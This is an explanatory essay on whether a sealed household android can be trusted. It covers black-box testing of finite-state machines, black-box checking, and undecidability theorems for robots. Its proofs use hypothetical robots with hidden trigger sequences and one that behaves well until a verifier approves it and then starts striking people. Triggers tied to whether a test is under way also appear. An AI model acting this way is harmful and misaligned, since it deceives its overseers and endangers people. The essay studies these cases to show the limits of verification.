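# Whether a robot can be trusted when its operator cannot inspect or change its program

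## The question and its terms

A robot's program is all the code and trained neural networks that turn its sensor readings into actions. Most people who use a robot did not help create its program and can neither read nor change it. The question is whether they can still have good reason to rely on the robot. Computer scientists have studied what tests can reveal about a machine whose program is hidden, statisticians have studied how much a record without failures proves, and engineers have studied how to limit a machine's actions without changing its program.

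The operator uses the robot and is responsible for its use but did not build it. The maker is the company that wrote or trained the program and may be able to read and update it. The operator wants assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim about the robot's behaviour under stated conditions. Assurance is narrower than the trust people place in one another, though in everyday speech people call both "trust".

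### A household android

A family buys an android to do the housework. They can talk to it, give it a list of chores and mark rooms it must stay out of. They can watch it for as long as they like, put a doll on the floor in front of it to see how it reacts, and switch it off. They cannot read or change its program, or run a copy of it on another computer. They also cannot inspect the android's memory or restore it to an earlier state. Switching the android off stops its motors, but it may still have what it stored about the house when it restarts.

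The closest product on the market to the family's android is NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X, and we can assume the android has the same body. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO is about 168 cm tall, weighs about 30 kg and costs $20,000. It has four microphones and fish-eye cameras, can lift 70 kg, and runs for about four hours on a charge. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that owners set its schedule by voice or in an app, and can let a 1X employee remotely steer it through jobs it has not yet learned.

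### Why a program may be closed

The most familiar reason is that the maker keeps the readable form of the program secret, and often backs this up with a contract. Under Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement*, for example, buyers of a household robot agree, with some exceptions, not to disassemble or reverse engineer any part of its software.

Sealed hardware can keep a program closed even if the maker publishes all of its code. If an android encrypts its memory and has no port for reading it, the family can study the published code and still not know whether their own android runs it.

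Learned models would be hard to inspect even if they were published and the robot had an open port. The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has all the weights can compute what the network does with a given input, but nobody can yet tell from the weights of a large network how it will behave across all the inputs it will meet.

These obstacles call for different remedies. A regulator can order a maker to disclose its code. Attestation, technical evidence that a device is running a particular program, can work around a sealed casing. Neither helps much when no one, including the maker's engineers, understands the weights.

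Being unable to inspect a program is also different from being unable to alter it. A program burned into a chip can be public but impossible to alter. NEO's owners can help to alter a program they cannot see, because every session with a remote employee also trains the underlying model, SMARTmania reports. An operator who discovers a fault but can't alter the program has few options beyond keeping the robot away from the situation in which it failed, asking the maker for a repair, or getting rid of it.

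Whether anyone else can inspect or change the program also matters. If the maker can read it, the maker (or an inspector it lets in) may have evidence that the family lacks, and part of the family's problem is then deciding whom to believe. If the source code was lost when the maker went bankrupt and the casing is sealed, nobody can do more than observe the robot from outside. In this case, the maker of the family's android can read the written code, run the learned parts in simulation, and replace either with a software update.

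### What fixed hardware settles

The family does know something about the android's body. Calling the hardware fixed means assuming that its memory, sensors and motors stay as they were on the day of purchase, and that their limits are known.

A state is one complete configuration of the machine's memory, and together with the next input it determines what the machine does next. A finite memory has a finite number of states, but there are far too many to check individually. A single kilobyte holds 8,192 bits, so it can take 2^8192 configurations, a number with 2,467 digits, and a robot that runs neural networks needs far more than a kilobyte.

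The sensors are a fixed set of channels, each of which can deliver only finitely many values, so only finitely many different inputs can arrive at any one moment. The radio counts as one of these sensors. NEO connects over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, and a command from a remote employee is an input just as a camera image is. A software update is different because it replaces the program, and what the family learned by watching the robot was about the old program.

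A robot's motors, if known, give an upper limit on its force and speed. NEO moves its limbs with synthetic tendons, which also limit how much force it can exert by accident, SlashGear reports. These limits help, but a robot strong enough for heavy work will also be strong enough to hurt someone. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* counts this among the field's basic trade-offs. Even a weak robot could cause harm by nudging a person at the top of a staircase or leaving a pan on a lit stove.

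The android's maximum strength is hard to establish as "known". In its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), 1X describes its published specifications and performance data as a general illustration and does not warrant that any product will match them. The family could measure the android's strength by asking it to lift heavier and heavier boxes, but this would show only how much force the program lets the motors produce, which may be well below what they can produce. Finding the real limit requires somebody to test the motors themselves on a bench.

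### Access, testing and verification

Black-box access to a system means being able only to give it inputs and observe its outputs, while white-box access also includes reading its program. The family has limited black-box access, since they can't choose every input (the radio, for example) and their only record of the outputs is what they happen to see or film.

Testing samples cases. Verification shows that a property holds in every case. The difference is easiest to see with an example from Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a survey of 247 papers on robot testing. They work with an imaginary restaurant robot that must not crash into people and must not exceed 0.8 metres per second. Both are behavioural properties, that is, properties of what the robot does over time and not of how its code is written. To test the speed limit, someone sends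 the robot across the room fifty times and measures. To verify it, someone proves from the program, together with a mathematical description of the motors and the floor, that no sequence of inputs ever produces a higher speed. The proof covers journeys that nobody will ever try. Its weak spot is the description, which may be wrong about the floor. (Engineers also use "verification" loosely for any check against a requirement, tests included.)

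The family can only test the robot externally, by putting it in chosen situations and recording its behaviour. Chur and colleagues distinguish static testing, which examines software without running it, from dynamic testing, which runs it. Static testing needs the program, so the family can only use dynamic testing. In a proper test case, the tester fixes a starting condition, supplies an input, compares what happens with an expected outcome, and checks the condition of the robot and its surroundings afterwards. A robot's starting condition includes its internal map and its estimate of its own position. The family can put the robot and the chairs back where they were, but they can't see or reset the robot's map, so two runs that look identical to them may be different tests.

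Makers also have the advantage of simulation, which lets them run a program through many scenes cheaply and without breaking anything. Of the papers in the survey that deal mainly with the test environment, 43 concern simulated tests and 13 concern real-world tests. An operator without a copy of the program can test it only in the real world and in real time.

Software engineering distinguishes a failure, which here is something the robot does wrong, from a fault, which is the error in the program that causes it. The family can observe failures and guess at the faults behind them, but because they can't inspect the program, they can't look for a fault that hasn't yet caused a failure.

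### Trusted to do what?

The question "Can the android be trusted?" can be answered only once someone specifies what the android is supposed to do, where, and how often it may fail.

Makers fill in some of these blanks. SMARTmania reports that 1X blocks cooking entirely on the first NEOs. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) warns that Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, is not intended for use in homes or near children. A buyer could have excellent evidence about how Spot behaves in a factory and still not know whether to trust it in a nursery.

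The place matters so much because a robot that performs well in one setting often performs badly in another. Robots trained in simulation can perform impressive routines until an unexpected kerb or small child gets in the way. Hindustan Times credits Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, with comparing them to blindfolded gymnasts. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) similarly argues that demonstrations show a robot under ideal conditions and leave out the rare and messy situations that decide whether it is safe around people. A home with pets, clutter and changing light has many such situations.

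Here are three claims that the family might want to be sure of, from weakest to strongest:

1. When the android unloads the dishwasher in this kitchen, with only adults present who are used to it, it strikes someone hard enough to bruise at most once in a thousand loads.
2. Whatever chore it is doing in this house, and whoever is there, a visiting toddler included, it strikes someone that hard at most once in 100,000 hours of work.
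3. It never strikes anyone that hard, in any house, whatever people tell it and whatever signals reach it.

The last claim implies the other two, and the second implies the first, provided a dishwasher load takes less than an hour. The three claims need very different evidence. At one load a day, the dishwasher claim allows about one bruise every three years, so a household could get some sense of whether it is true. At one four-hour charge a day, the android would need about 68 years to work 100,000 hours. The claim about every house gives no rate and sets no limit on conditions, so it covers every case and is the kind of claim verification is meant to establish.

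Even these are less precise than they seem. SMARTmania reports that NEO nearly toppled while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial, with a person steering it at the time. If the thirty-kilogram robot had fallen on somebody, it could have bruised them without any command to strike. The family has to decide whether their claim covers falls and whether it covers the hours when a remote employee is controlling the robot.

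### How today's humanoids are built and sold

Robot software usually comes in layers. In the restaurant robot that Chur and colleagues describe, a top layer breaks a goal such as delivering an order into tasks, a middle layer tracks progress and replans when something blocks the way, and a bottom layer handles navigation, movement and perception. Engineers once programmed much of this by hand, but humanoid makers now train large parts of it. A learned model called Redwood controls NEO's walking and hands together, and a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, handles conversation. 1X (2026) runs this software on a computer inside the robot and uses reinforcement learning in simulation, a method in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. The no-go areas and the block on cooking are presumably ordinary written rules placed around the learned parts. The family's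 android would therefore combine code that a programmer could follow line by line with networks too opaque for anyone to read that way.

For now, a person often supplies part of a robot's skill. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in 2025, the robot completed no task on its own, according to SlashGear, and a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. The rings on NEO's ears change colour while a remote employee is connected, so anyone judging the program by watching the robot needs to check the rings.

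Counts of humanoid robots vary by source. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. That figure excludes consumer and military machines. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted roughly 19,100 shipped worldwide, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), while Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), which also reports the lower counts. Differing definitions may explain some of the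 gap. The federation's definition requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in places designed for people, but it does not require legs.

Shipped robots are not necessarily in use, and the counts of what they are used for conflict. Counterpoint attributes more than 60% of the half-year's shipments to entertainment, data collection or research, while Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 70% to industrial and commercial applications. Perhaps the counts differ because a dancing robot hired out for events can be classed as commercial. Other evidence fits Counterpoint's figure better. Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, estimates that of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, only a number in the low thousands actually work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The federation's secretary general also told Reuters that many of the machines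 in her own tally were not doing productive work.

Home use is further behind. 1X announced full-scale production in April 2026, with first customer shipments planned for that year, and claims to have sold its first year's capacity of over 10,000 robots in five days. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Buyers therefore cannot yet consult long records of humanoids working unsupervised among families.

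The documents buyers see early on contain little about what they may inspect or change. 1X's pre-order terms restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid resale, but neither allow nor forbid reading or modifying its software. Buyers see fuller Terms of Sale at the time of purchase. Neato's licence for a simpler household machine forbids both modification and reverse engineering, which shows that a maker can impose such terms but not that humanoid makers generally do. The controls that 1X advertises to owners cover chores, schedules, no-go zones and face blurring, rather than access to the program. According to The Robot Report, 1X also expects NEO's abilities to grow with every software update, so the program a family has got to know may change from one month to the next.

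## What tests from outside can establish about a sealed machine

Most of the theory of testing sealed machines concerns finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a finite number of states and possible inputs, and a fixed rule determines its output and next state from its current state and input. A robot with a fixed amount of memory fits this description if we treat its sensor readings as inputs and its motor commands as outputs. An android has too many states to draw, so a turnstile is an easier first example.

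### A turnstile with two states

Soucha (2019), in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*, describes a coin-operated turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. A visitor can insert a coin or push the bar. The turnstile starts out locked, and this table is its complete specification:

| State | Input | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Push | Bar stays shut | Locked |
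| Locked | Coin | None | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Push | Bar turns | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | None | Unlocked |

Testing every row of the turnstile's table once can miss a fault. Suppose a tester does this with a sealed turnstile, resetting it before each of three tests: push; coin, coin; and coin, push. Soucha gives an example of a faulty turnstile that passes all three. A second coin locks its bar again, so a visitor who pays twice can't get in. The tester did insert two coins, but a coin never produces a visible response, so the test couldn't reveal the fault.

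The tester has to push the bar after the second coin to catch the fault. This push is a separating sequence, which is a series of inputs (here only one) to which two states respond differently. Testers use these sequences to work out which state a machine has moved to.

If the sealed turnstile has only two states, three tests are enough to confirm every row of its table: push; coin, push, push, push; and coin, coin, push. (The two longer tests are Soucha's.) The single push shows that the turnstile starts in a state where the bar is shut. In the longest test, the bar turns after the coin, so the coin must have led to the other state. The remaining pushes show that the bar then shuts and stays shut. The last test shows that a second coin changes nothing. The tester can then be sure that the turnstile will follow the table as long as the mechanism stays the same.

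But the turnstile might have three states. Soucha describes one that keeps track of up to two coins and lets a visitor through for each. It passes all three tests and departs from the table only when someone inserts two coins and then pushes twice, since the bar turns both times. The three tests give certainty only if the turnstile is known to have two states. Otherwise they establish much less, and the tester can't count the states from outside.

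### Moore's thought experiments

The American mathematician Edward Moore published the founding paper on this subject, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, in 1956. According to *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996), he was the first to study what an experimenter can conclude about the inside of a finite machine from its inputs and outputs alone. He borrowed the word "gedanken" from physics to stress that these were thought experiments.

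One of Moore's problems was to find out which state a machine is in when the experimenter already has its full diagram. Calude and colleagues work through a machine with three states and two inputs, a and b, which displays a 0 in two of its states and a 1 in the third. If the experimenter enters a, a, b and writes down the display before the first input and after each one, the result is 0011, 0100 or 1000, which identifies the state the machine started in.

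This doesn't work for every machine. An input that separates two starting states may send two others to the same state, and then no further input can show which of those two the machine started in. For some machines every possible experiment has this problem, even though any two states taken on their own can be told apart. Calude and colleagues report that later writers saw this as a discrete version of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. So even a complete diagram of the android might not let the family work out what state it was in when it arrived.

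Identifying a machine without a diagram is even harder. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the number of states is unknown, because some other machine would give the same responses during the experiment and different ones later. For example, if the longest test had 1,000 inputs, a turnstile could count its inputs after every reset, follow the table for the first 1,000, and then leave the bar open. It would pass every test. It needs about 2,000 states, which fit in eleven bits of memory. If the tester then tried 10,000 inputs, a turnstile with a slightly larger counter would pass those tests too.

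Tests also cannot distinguish machines that differ only in construction. Calude and colleagues draw two ten-state machines that are wired differently but, when started in corresponding states, respond identically to every input sequence. This limitation matters little to an operator, because it is the robot's behaviour that can harm people. Calude and colleagues also prove that every machine has a smallest equivalent, which is unique except for the names of its states. External testing could reveal at most this smallest equivalent, which would be enough to answer any question about what the machine will do.

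### What a limit on the number of states buys

The counting turnstile needs memory for its counter. If the tester knows the maximum number of states the sealed machine can have, the counter can only count up to a known limit, and Moore's argument no longer applies.

If the specification has n states and the sealed machine has at most m, some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs after a reset will reveal any difference between them. For the two-state table and a turnstile with at most three states, the limit is four inputs, the same number it took to expose the turnstile that remembers two coins. A tester could run all sixteen sequences of four coins and pushes from a reset and know for certain whether such a turnstile matches the table.

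Running every sequence quickly becomes impossible. With ten inputs and a hundred states on each side, there would be 10^199 sequences to try. Conformance testing, which means checking a sealed machine against a known specification, gets by with far fewer by making use of the specification. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 each described a method that works as follows:

1. Reset the machine and enter the inputs that ought to lead to a chosen state.
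2. Enter one of the d possible inputs and check the response.
3. Enter a separating sequence to check that the machine has moved to the right state.
4. Repeat until every input has been tried in every state, with every separating sequence that the check requires.

For a specification with n states and d inputs, the tester must check d × n transitions. Each check may need up to n separating sequences, and running each sequence takes a number of inputs roughly proportional to n. In his lecture slides *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis explains that the total length is therefore of order d × n³, and that for some machines no shorter test will do. With 100 states and ten inputs, d × n³ is ten million. At one input a second, the test would take about 116 days, which is long but not unreasonable for an important machine.

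Many machines are easier to test. If each state displays its own distinct output, the tester need only try every transition once. For almost all specifications, in the mathematical sense, Yannakakis gives a test length only slightly greater than d × n, which would cut the hundred-state test from months to hours or days. That result describes machines drawn at random, so it may not apply to a program that somebody wrote or trained for a purpose.

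All of these figures assume that the sealed machine has no more states than its specification. If it may have k extra states, the length of the test grows by a factor of d^k, because the tester has to try every sequence of k inputs from each known state in case one leads to an extra state. Allowing for one extra state increases the 116 days to more than three years, and allowing for six increases them to about 317,000 years. The tester therefore has to choose a limit for k. As Soucha explains, passing the test then guarantees that if the machine still differs from its specification, it has more than k extra states.

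### The combination lock

The worst case for a tester is a machine that behaves like a combination lock. For example, the android might accept ten different commands and do something dangerous after a particular sequence of eleven. Until the sequence is complete, it carries out each command normally, so the tester gets no hint of being close. Any wrong command means the sequence must start over.

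There are 10^11 (100 billion) sequences of eleven commands, and trying them all at one per second would take about 3,170 years. If every sequence is equally likely to be the secret one, a tester has about one chance in 3,170 of finding it within a year. The lock needs only twelve states to track progress through the sequence, and four bits of memory can record the current state.

No testing strategy can rule out a secret eleven-step combination in fewer than 10^11 inputs. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) proves this with a short argument. Suppose a tester declares a machine safe after fewer than 10^11 inputs. Each input completes at most one new eleven-step sequence, so at least one of the 10^11 possible sequences never came up. A machine with that sequence as its secret combination would have given the same responses, and the tester would have wrongly declared it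 safe too. The responses therefore do not justify the verdict.

The same paper shows how much inside information can help. Someone who is told the combination can confirm it in eleven steps. Similarly, if an engineer who has read the program warns the family about a particular sequence of commands, the family can check the warning in an afternoon, even though they could never have found the sequence themselves.

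A hidden trigger of this sort can be accidental. A programming error might appear only after a particular series of events, such as a cancelled chore, then a low battery, then a request from a second person. The presence or absence of signs that a test is under way could also be part of a trigger.

Tests are better at finding short triggers. Suppose the family has ten chores for the android, each taking ten minutes, and can start afresh before each sequence. Trying every series of three chores would take about three weeks of round-the-clock work, every series of four about nine months, and every series of eleven about 21 million years. The family can therefore rule out the simplest triggers, provided that a trigger depends only on the sequence of chores and not on the time of day, the state of the kitchen or the people in the room.

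### Fixed hardware as a limit

The android's fixed memory limits its number of states. One gigabyte holds about eight billion bits, so it allows 2^(8 billion) states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

In principle this changes the family's position. Moore's objection was that a larger machine could always be hiding behind the same responses, and no machine larger than this fits inside the android. Some finite series of tests would therefore settle every question about its behaviour. (The undecidability results about computer programs, which concern unlimited memory, don't strictly apply to it either.)

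The limit is useless in practice because a complete test would have to check every state at least once. A machine that had passed through a billion states a second since the Big Bang would have passed through about 4 × 10^26 by now. Just twelve of the billion bytes in a gigabyte of memory allow more states than that.

External tests can therefore refute, but not establish, the strongest of the family's three claims, that the android never strikes anyone hard enough to bruise. A single such strike would refute it. To be certain of the claim without reading the program, the family would need something other than tests.

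The number might shrink if, as Peled and colleagues suggest, the relevant n is the complexity of the system with respect to the property in question, which may be far smaller than that of the whole system. Their example is a telephone exchange with millions of lines of code, only a small part of which affects call waiting. Similarly, whether the android ever exceeds a walking speed of one metre per second might depend on a few dozen states and not on its gigabytes of household maps. If so, a conformance test of that one property might be feasible. But the family can't establish from outside that the maps make no difference. They would have to take the word of somebody who has seen how the program is put together.

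### Learning a model while looking for violations

Conformance testing requires a full specification, but the family has at most a few rules, such as "stay out of the study". Peled and colleagues intended black-box checking for users like them, who must decide whether to accept a system without access to its design or internal structure. The method builds a model of the sealed machine from its responses and searches the model for violations of a rule.

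Suppose the turnstile's rule is that nobody gets through before paying. The learning program resets the turnstile, inserts a coin and pushes three times, and records that the bar turns once and then stays shut. It then builds the simplest model that fits these results. As Soucha shows, the turnstile in that model starts unlocked, because the program has not yet tried pushing before inserting a coin. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path through a model, finds that a visitor in this model could get through without paying. The tester then tries pushing first on the real turnstile. The bar stays shut, so the model was wrong, and the learning program corrects it. If the bar had turned, the tester would have found a real violation.

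Once the model contains no violations, the method runs further tests to look for differences between the model and the machine. If it finds one, it improves the model and runs the model checker again. If it finds none, it stops and reports that it found no evidence of a violation.

The advantage over ordinary testing is that testers can use the model to decide where to look. The 1999 paper proposed checking every intermediate model, but for a long time most users ran the model checker only once, after learning the whole model. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, measured what those users were losing. They took 77 models of real software, including Bluetooth devices, programs for secure network connections, and controllers from ASML, a manufacturer of chip-making equipment. The smallest model had three states and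 one of the larger ones had 3,966. Each came with a list of safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. The researchers repeated every run with fifty random seeds.

Where the method could learn the full model, checking the intermediate models found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the full model first. A query is one sequence of inputs and the responses to it. On the ASML controllers, many of which were too complex to learn in full, the method still found 94% of the violations. For the controller with 3,966 states, rough models averaging 29 states were enough to find all five rules it broke.

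Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with standard testing, which works from the rules alone and learns no model, on 27 violations in some of the simpler systems. Black-box checking found all 27 in every one of its fifty runs, after an average of 260 queries. Standard testing found 19 of the 27 at least once but only seven every time, and it averaged 1,498 tests for the violations it found. The conference version, *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), reports slightly better overall figures of 3% of the queries and 96% of the controllers' violations.

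These are good results for anyone who wants to find faults without seeing a program. If each query to the android took ten minutes, 260 of them would take less than two days. The results are weaker evidence about faults that are hard to find, because the experimenters tested simulations, and the simulations of network software ran from models that earlier researchers had obtained by automated learning. If a real program contained a combination lock that the earlier learning missed, the lock is missing from the benchmark too, so the benchmark cannot test whether a method would find it. The ASML controllers are better evidence, because their code was generated from known state machines and researchers could prove the learned models correct. The 94% is an average, though, and for one controller the method found three of eight violations.

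A clean result does not prove that a machine is safe. Both versions of the evaluation point out that nobody can be sure a learned model is correct without a strong assumption, such as a limit on the number of states, and that such assumptions are usually unrealistic. The conference version adds that a guessed limit is dangerous if it is too low and wasteful if it is too high. It concludes that the main purpose of black-box checking might be to find faults quickly.

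### Where a physical robot departs from the theory

Peled and colleagues assume a limit on the number of states. They also assume that the tester can reset the system to its one initial state at any time and knows every possible input, and that the system is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same move from the same state on the same input. A network server on a laboratory computer comes close to meeting these conditions, but a household android does not.

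Switching the android off and on is not a reliable reset, because its memory may survive a restart. If a fault appears after 1,000 hours of total running time, restarts would not prevent it. The family could spend years on ten-minute tests that each seem to start afresh, without realising that they were all part of one long test. The maker can avoid this by saving a copy of the program's memory and loading it again before each run.

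Testing without a reset is possible in theory. Yannakakis describes a randomised procedure, developed with David Lee, that very probably produces an adequate test of length d × n⁴ × log n. For the hundred-state machine, this test is several hundred times as long as the one with a reset. The procedure also assumes that the machine can get from any state to any other. An android that permanently remembers each visitor's face can't return to its state before the visit, so the family can see only once how it reacts to meeting a particular child for the first time.

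The android has too many possible inputs to test individually. Its inputs are strictly discrete, but even a black-and-white picture of ten dots by ten has 2^100 possible versions, more than 10^30, and the length of a conformance test grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. Testers therefore group inputs. In the evaluation by Pellen and colleagues, a component called an adapter translates a short list of abstract inputs into the detailed messages that the software accepts. The family groups inputs informally when it treats "doll on the floor" as a single input.

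Grouping makes testing manageable, but it assumes that the android treats everything in the group alike. The android might stop for the doll at noon and step on it at dusk, or recognise a doll lying on its back but not one lying face down. The family can vary the lighting and the pose, but they cannot find out which differences affect the program's response, because two images that look the same to a person may differ in thousands of pixels.

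Grouping also makes a deterministic robot look unpredictable. If the family puts the doll down twice and the android stops only once, the cause may be a shadow, the exact angle of its head, something it stored yesterday, or a random choice by the program. A learning program built for deterministic machines cannot record two different responses to the same input in the same state, so it would have to add states to its model that don't exist in the robot.

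Yannakakis presents the theory of testing unpredictable machines as a game between the tester and the system. In the hardest version, the tester must be able to expose a fault whatever choices the machine makes, as if an opponent were making them to hide it. Just working out whether the tester has a winning strategy can then take time that grows exponentially with the size of the machine. Testing is easier if the machine's choices are random and it can be reliably reset. If some sequence of inputs can then expose a fault, a tester who keeps resetting the machine and repeating that sequence will see the fault with a probability that approaches one. The tester still has to include the right sequence among those to repeat, and a machine that has passed every trial so far could fail the next one, so such testing can estimate a failure rate but can't prove that the machine has no fault.

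## Whether reading the program would settle the question

An engineer who could read the android's program would notice things that tests miss. A secret sequence of eleven commands might take thousands of years to find by trial, but in the code it could be a few lines that a programmer spots in an afternoon. Suppose the maker gives the family the written code, the network weights and the tools to run them, and the family hires an engineer to study it all. Could the engineer say for certain whether the android will ever strike someone?

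### Rice's theorem

No method answers questions like this for every computer program. The basic case is the halting problem, working out whether a given program will ever stop. Consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. The program is only a few clear lines long, but an engineer would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to know whether it stops.

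Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program whatever it answered.

Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann state it in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021), is that any non-trivial semantic property of computer programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever prints a particular word, and is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. It is undecidable if no procedure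 can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a hundred lines, which anyone can check.

### A version for robots

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, compute a result and stop. A robot's program keeps running and has to respond to each new sensor reading within a limited time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore proved a separate version of the theorem for such programs in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (2022).

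In each cycle, their robot reads its sensors and either sends signals to its motors or idles, using no more than a fixed number of instructions. A run is the resulting endless series of inputs and responses. The robot satisfies a property only if every possible run does. This matches the strongest of the family's three claims, that the android never strikes anyone hard enough to bruise.

The theorem covers properties that are non-trivial and also "regular", which involves two conditions:

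1. If a run violates the property, it still does so when the robot stands idle for a while first.
2. If a run of nothing but idling violates the property, it still does so when the robot does something else first.

The rule "never strikes anyone" is regular, because a robot that stands still for an hour and then strikes someone still breaks it, and a robot that only idles never does. The rule "unloads the dishwasher at least once" is not regular, because a robot that idles forever breaks it, but one that unloads the dishwasher and then idles forever follows it.

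The proof uses an android that stands still while it searches in the background for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the search ever stops, the android starts hitting people. To decide whether it will ever hit anyone, the engineer has to decide whether the search stops. Any other computation could replace this search, so a checker that was right about every android would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

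An idle robot violates some properties, such as returning to the dishwasher again and again forever. For these, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen reverse the construction, with a robot that does its job until the computation stops and then idles. In a more lifelike version from the 2021 report, the robot does its normal work, runs 100 steps of an unrelated computation in every cycle, and switches to different actions if the computation ends.

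The 2022 proof extends to show that, even with unlimited time, no procedure could confirm the good behavior of every well-behaved robot. In this model, someone who simulated longer and longer runs on every possible series of inputs would eventually catch any robot that can strike a person. Reading the program therefore leaves the engineer with the same imbalance as testing, in that bad behavior is easier to find than good behavior is to confirm.

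### A robot that waits for the verdict

The engineer could test the android as well as read its program. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that for any regular, non-trivial property, no verifier is right about every robot. A verifier is anyone or anything that has the robot's complete program, chooses its inputs round by round, and answers yes or no after a finite time. It need not be a computer program, so the result doesn't depend on the halting problem.

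The proof uses an android that behaves well until it receives the verifier's verdict. If the verdict is "yes, it never strikes anyone", the android starts striking people. If the verdict is "no", it behaves well forever. The verifier is wrong in both cases, for much the same reason as Turing's checker.

The proof assumes that the robot has access to the verifier's progress and verdict. A household comes close to meeting this condition, since a robot still at work a month after a test has in effect received a "yes". The proof also requires the verifier to give the same verdict whichever run it chooses to test. Otherwise the verifier could be right to answer "no" in one session because of what the robot would have done after a "yes" in another. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen admit that this requirement is quite strong, but they think a reliable verifier has to meet it.

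The proof does not require a verifier to approve a dangerous robot, which makes the theorem less alarming. An engineer who finds an instruction to start striking people after a yes will say no. The android then never hurts anyone, so the verdict is technically false, but the family loses only a harmless robot they would not have wanted anyway.

Even that "no" is a mistake only because the model lets the android react to the verdict the verifier actually gives. If the verdict were an ordinary sensor reading that could take either value, then in one possible run the android would receive a yes and hit someone. The android would therefore violate the property, and "no" would be correct.

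### Robots with finite memory

The robot version of Rice's theorem applies only to robots that have unlimited memory or can use an outside machine that does. The android meets neither condition because its memory and its maker's data centres are finite, so a Goldbach search would eventually run out of memory. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concede that unlimited memory is too strong an assumption in practice, but say the theorem at least indicates the limits a verifier may approach.

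The question is decidable if the robot's memory is finite. If finite-state machines can describe both the runs that a robot can produce and the runs that a rule permits, an algorithm can determine whether the rule permits all of the robot's runs. But, as with external testing, the android has far too many states to check them all. An engineer who reads the program can sometimes avoid most of this checking, for example by recognising a counter and calculating when it will finish, but many computations have no known shortcut.

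If some of the android's decisions depend on messages from an outside server, the engineer can't learn from its program what those messages will be. The engineer could try to prove that the android is safe whatever messages arrive. That proof would probably fail for an android that lets a remote employee steer its arms, because one possible series of messages steers an arm into somebody's face.

The theorem about verifiers applies even to robots with bounded memory, as does another result in the 2021 report, which concerns instructions that one robot sends to another. Suppose the family owns two identical androids. One is carrying a hot pan and can pass a toddler on the left, which is safe, or on the right, which is not. The other is about to tell it to go left or right. A checker receives both programs and the relevant data and must determine whether the instruction will be acceptable.

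In the proof, the sending android first runs the checker on its own case. If the checker predicts an acceptable instruction, the android sends "go right", and if it predicts an unacceptable one, the android sends "go left". The android must be able to run the checker without running out of memory, so the result covers only checkers whose use of time and memory stays within limits set by the size of their inputs. A maker could avoid this problem by running a much larger checker in its data centre and giving its robots no way to consult it.

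### What the theorems leave open

All of these theorems concern checkers that must give a correct yes or no answer for every robot. The 2021 report rules out "I don't know" as an answer. But the engineer has only one android to judge, and can refuse to approve it without a proof. An engineer who approves only robots proven to follow the rule will reject many harmless ones, but if the proofs are sound, will never approve one that breaks the rule.

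The maker can help by writing a program that is easy to prove things about. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen draw this lesson and call for "correctness-by-construction", which means developing a program so that its correctness follows from how it was built. In one form, called synthesis, software generates the robot's controller from a list of requirements. According to *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, synthesis takes more computation than other approaches and needs the most simplified picture of the world. Testing can handle the most complex and realistic systems but gives no formal guarantee. Model checking falls between the two, as do monitors that check a robot while it runs. However, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen believe that their theorems also rule out a general monitor for ethical conduct.

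### Proving things about a robot butler

Care-O-bot is a domestic robot with one arm and a tray, built by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA. One of them works in a suburban house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. The house has more than 50 sensors, including ones on the fridge door, the sofa and the television's power supply. A database of 31 default rules determined what the robot did, such as lowering its tray if it was raised and empty. Anyone who can program could read all 31 rules in an hour or so, but foreseeing how they will combine over a whole day is much harder.

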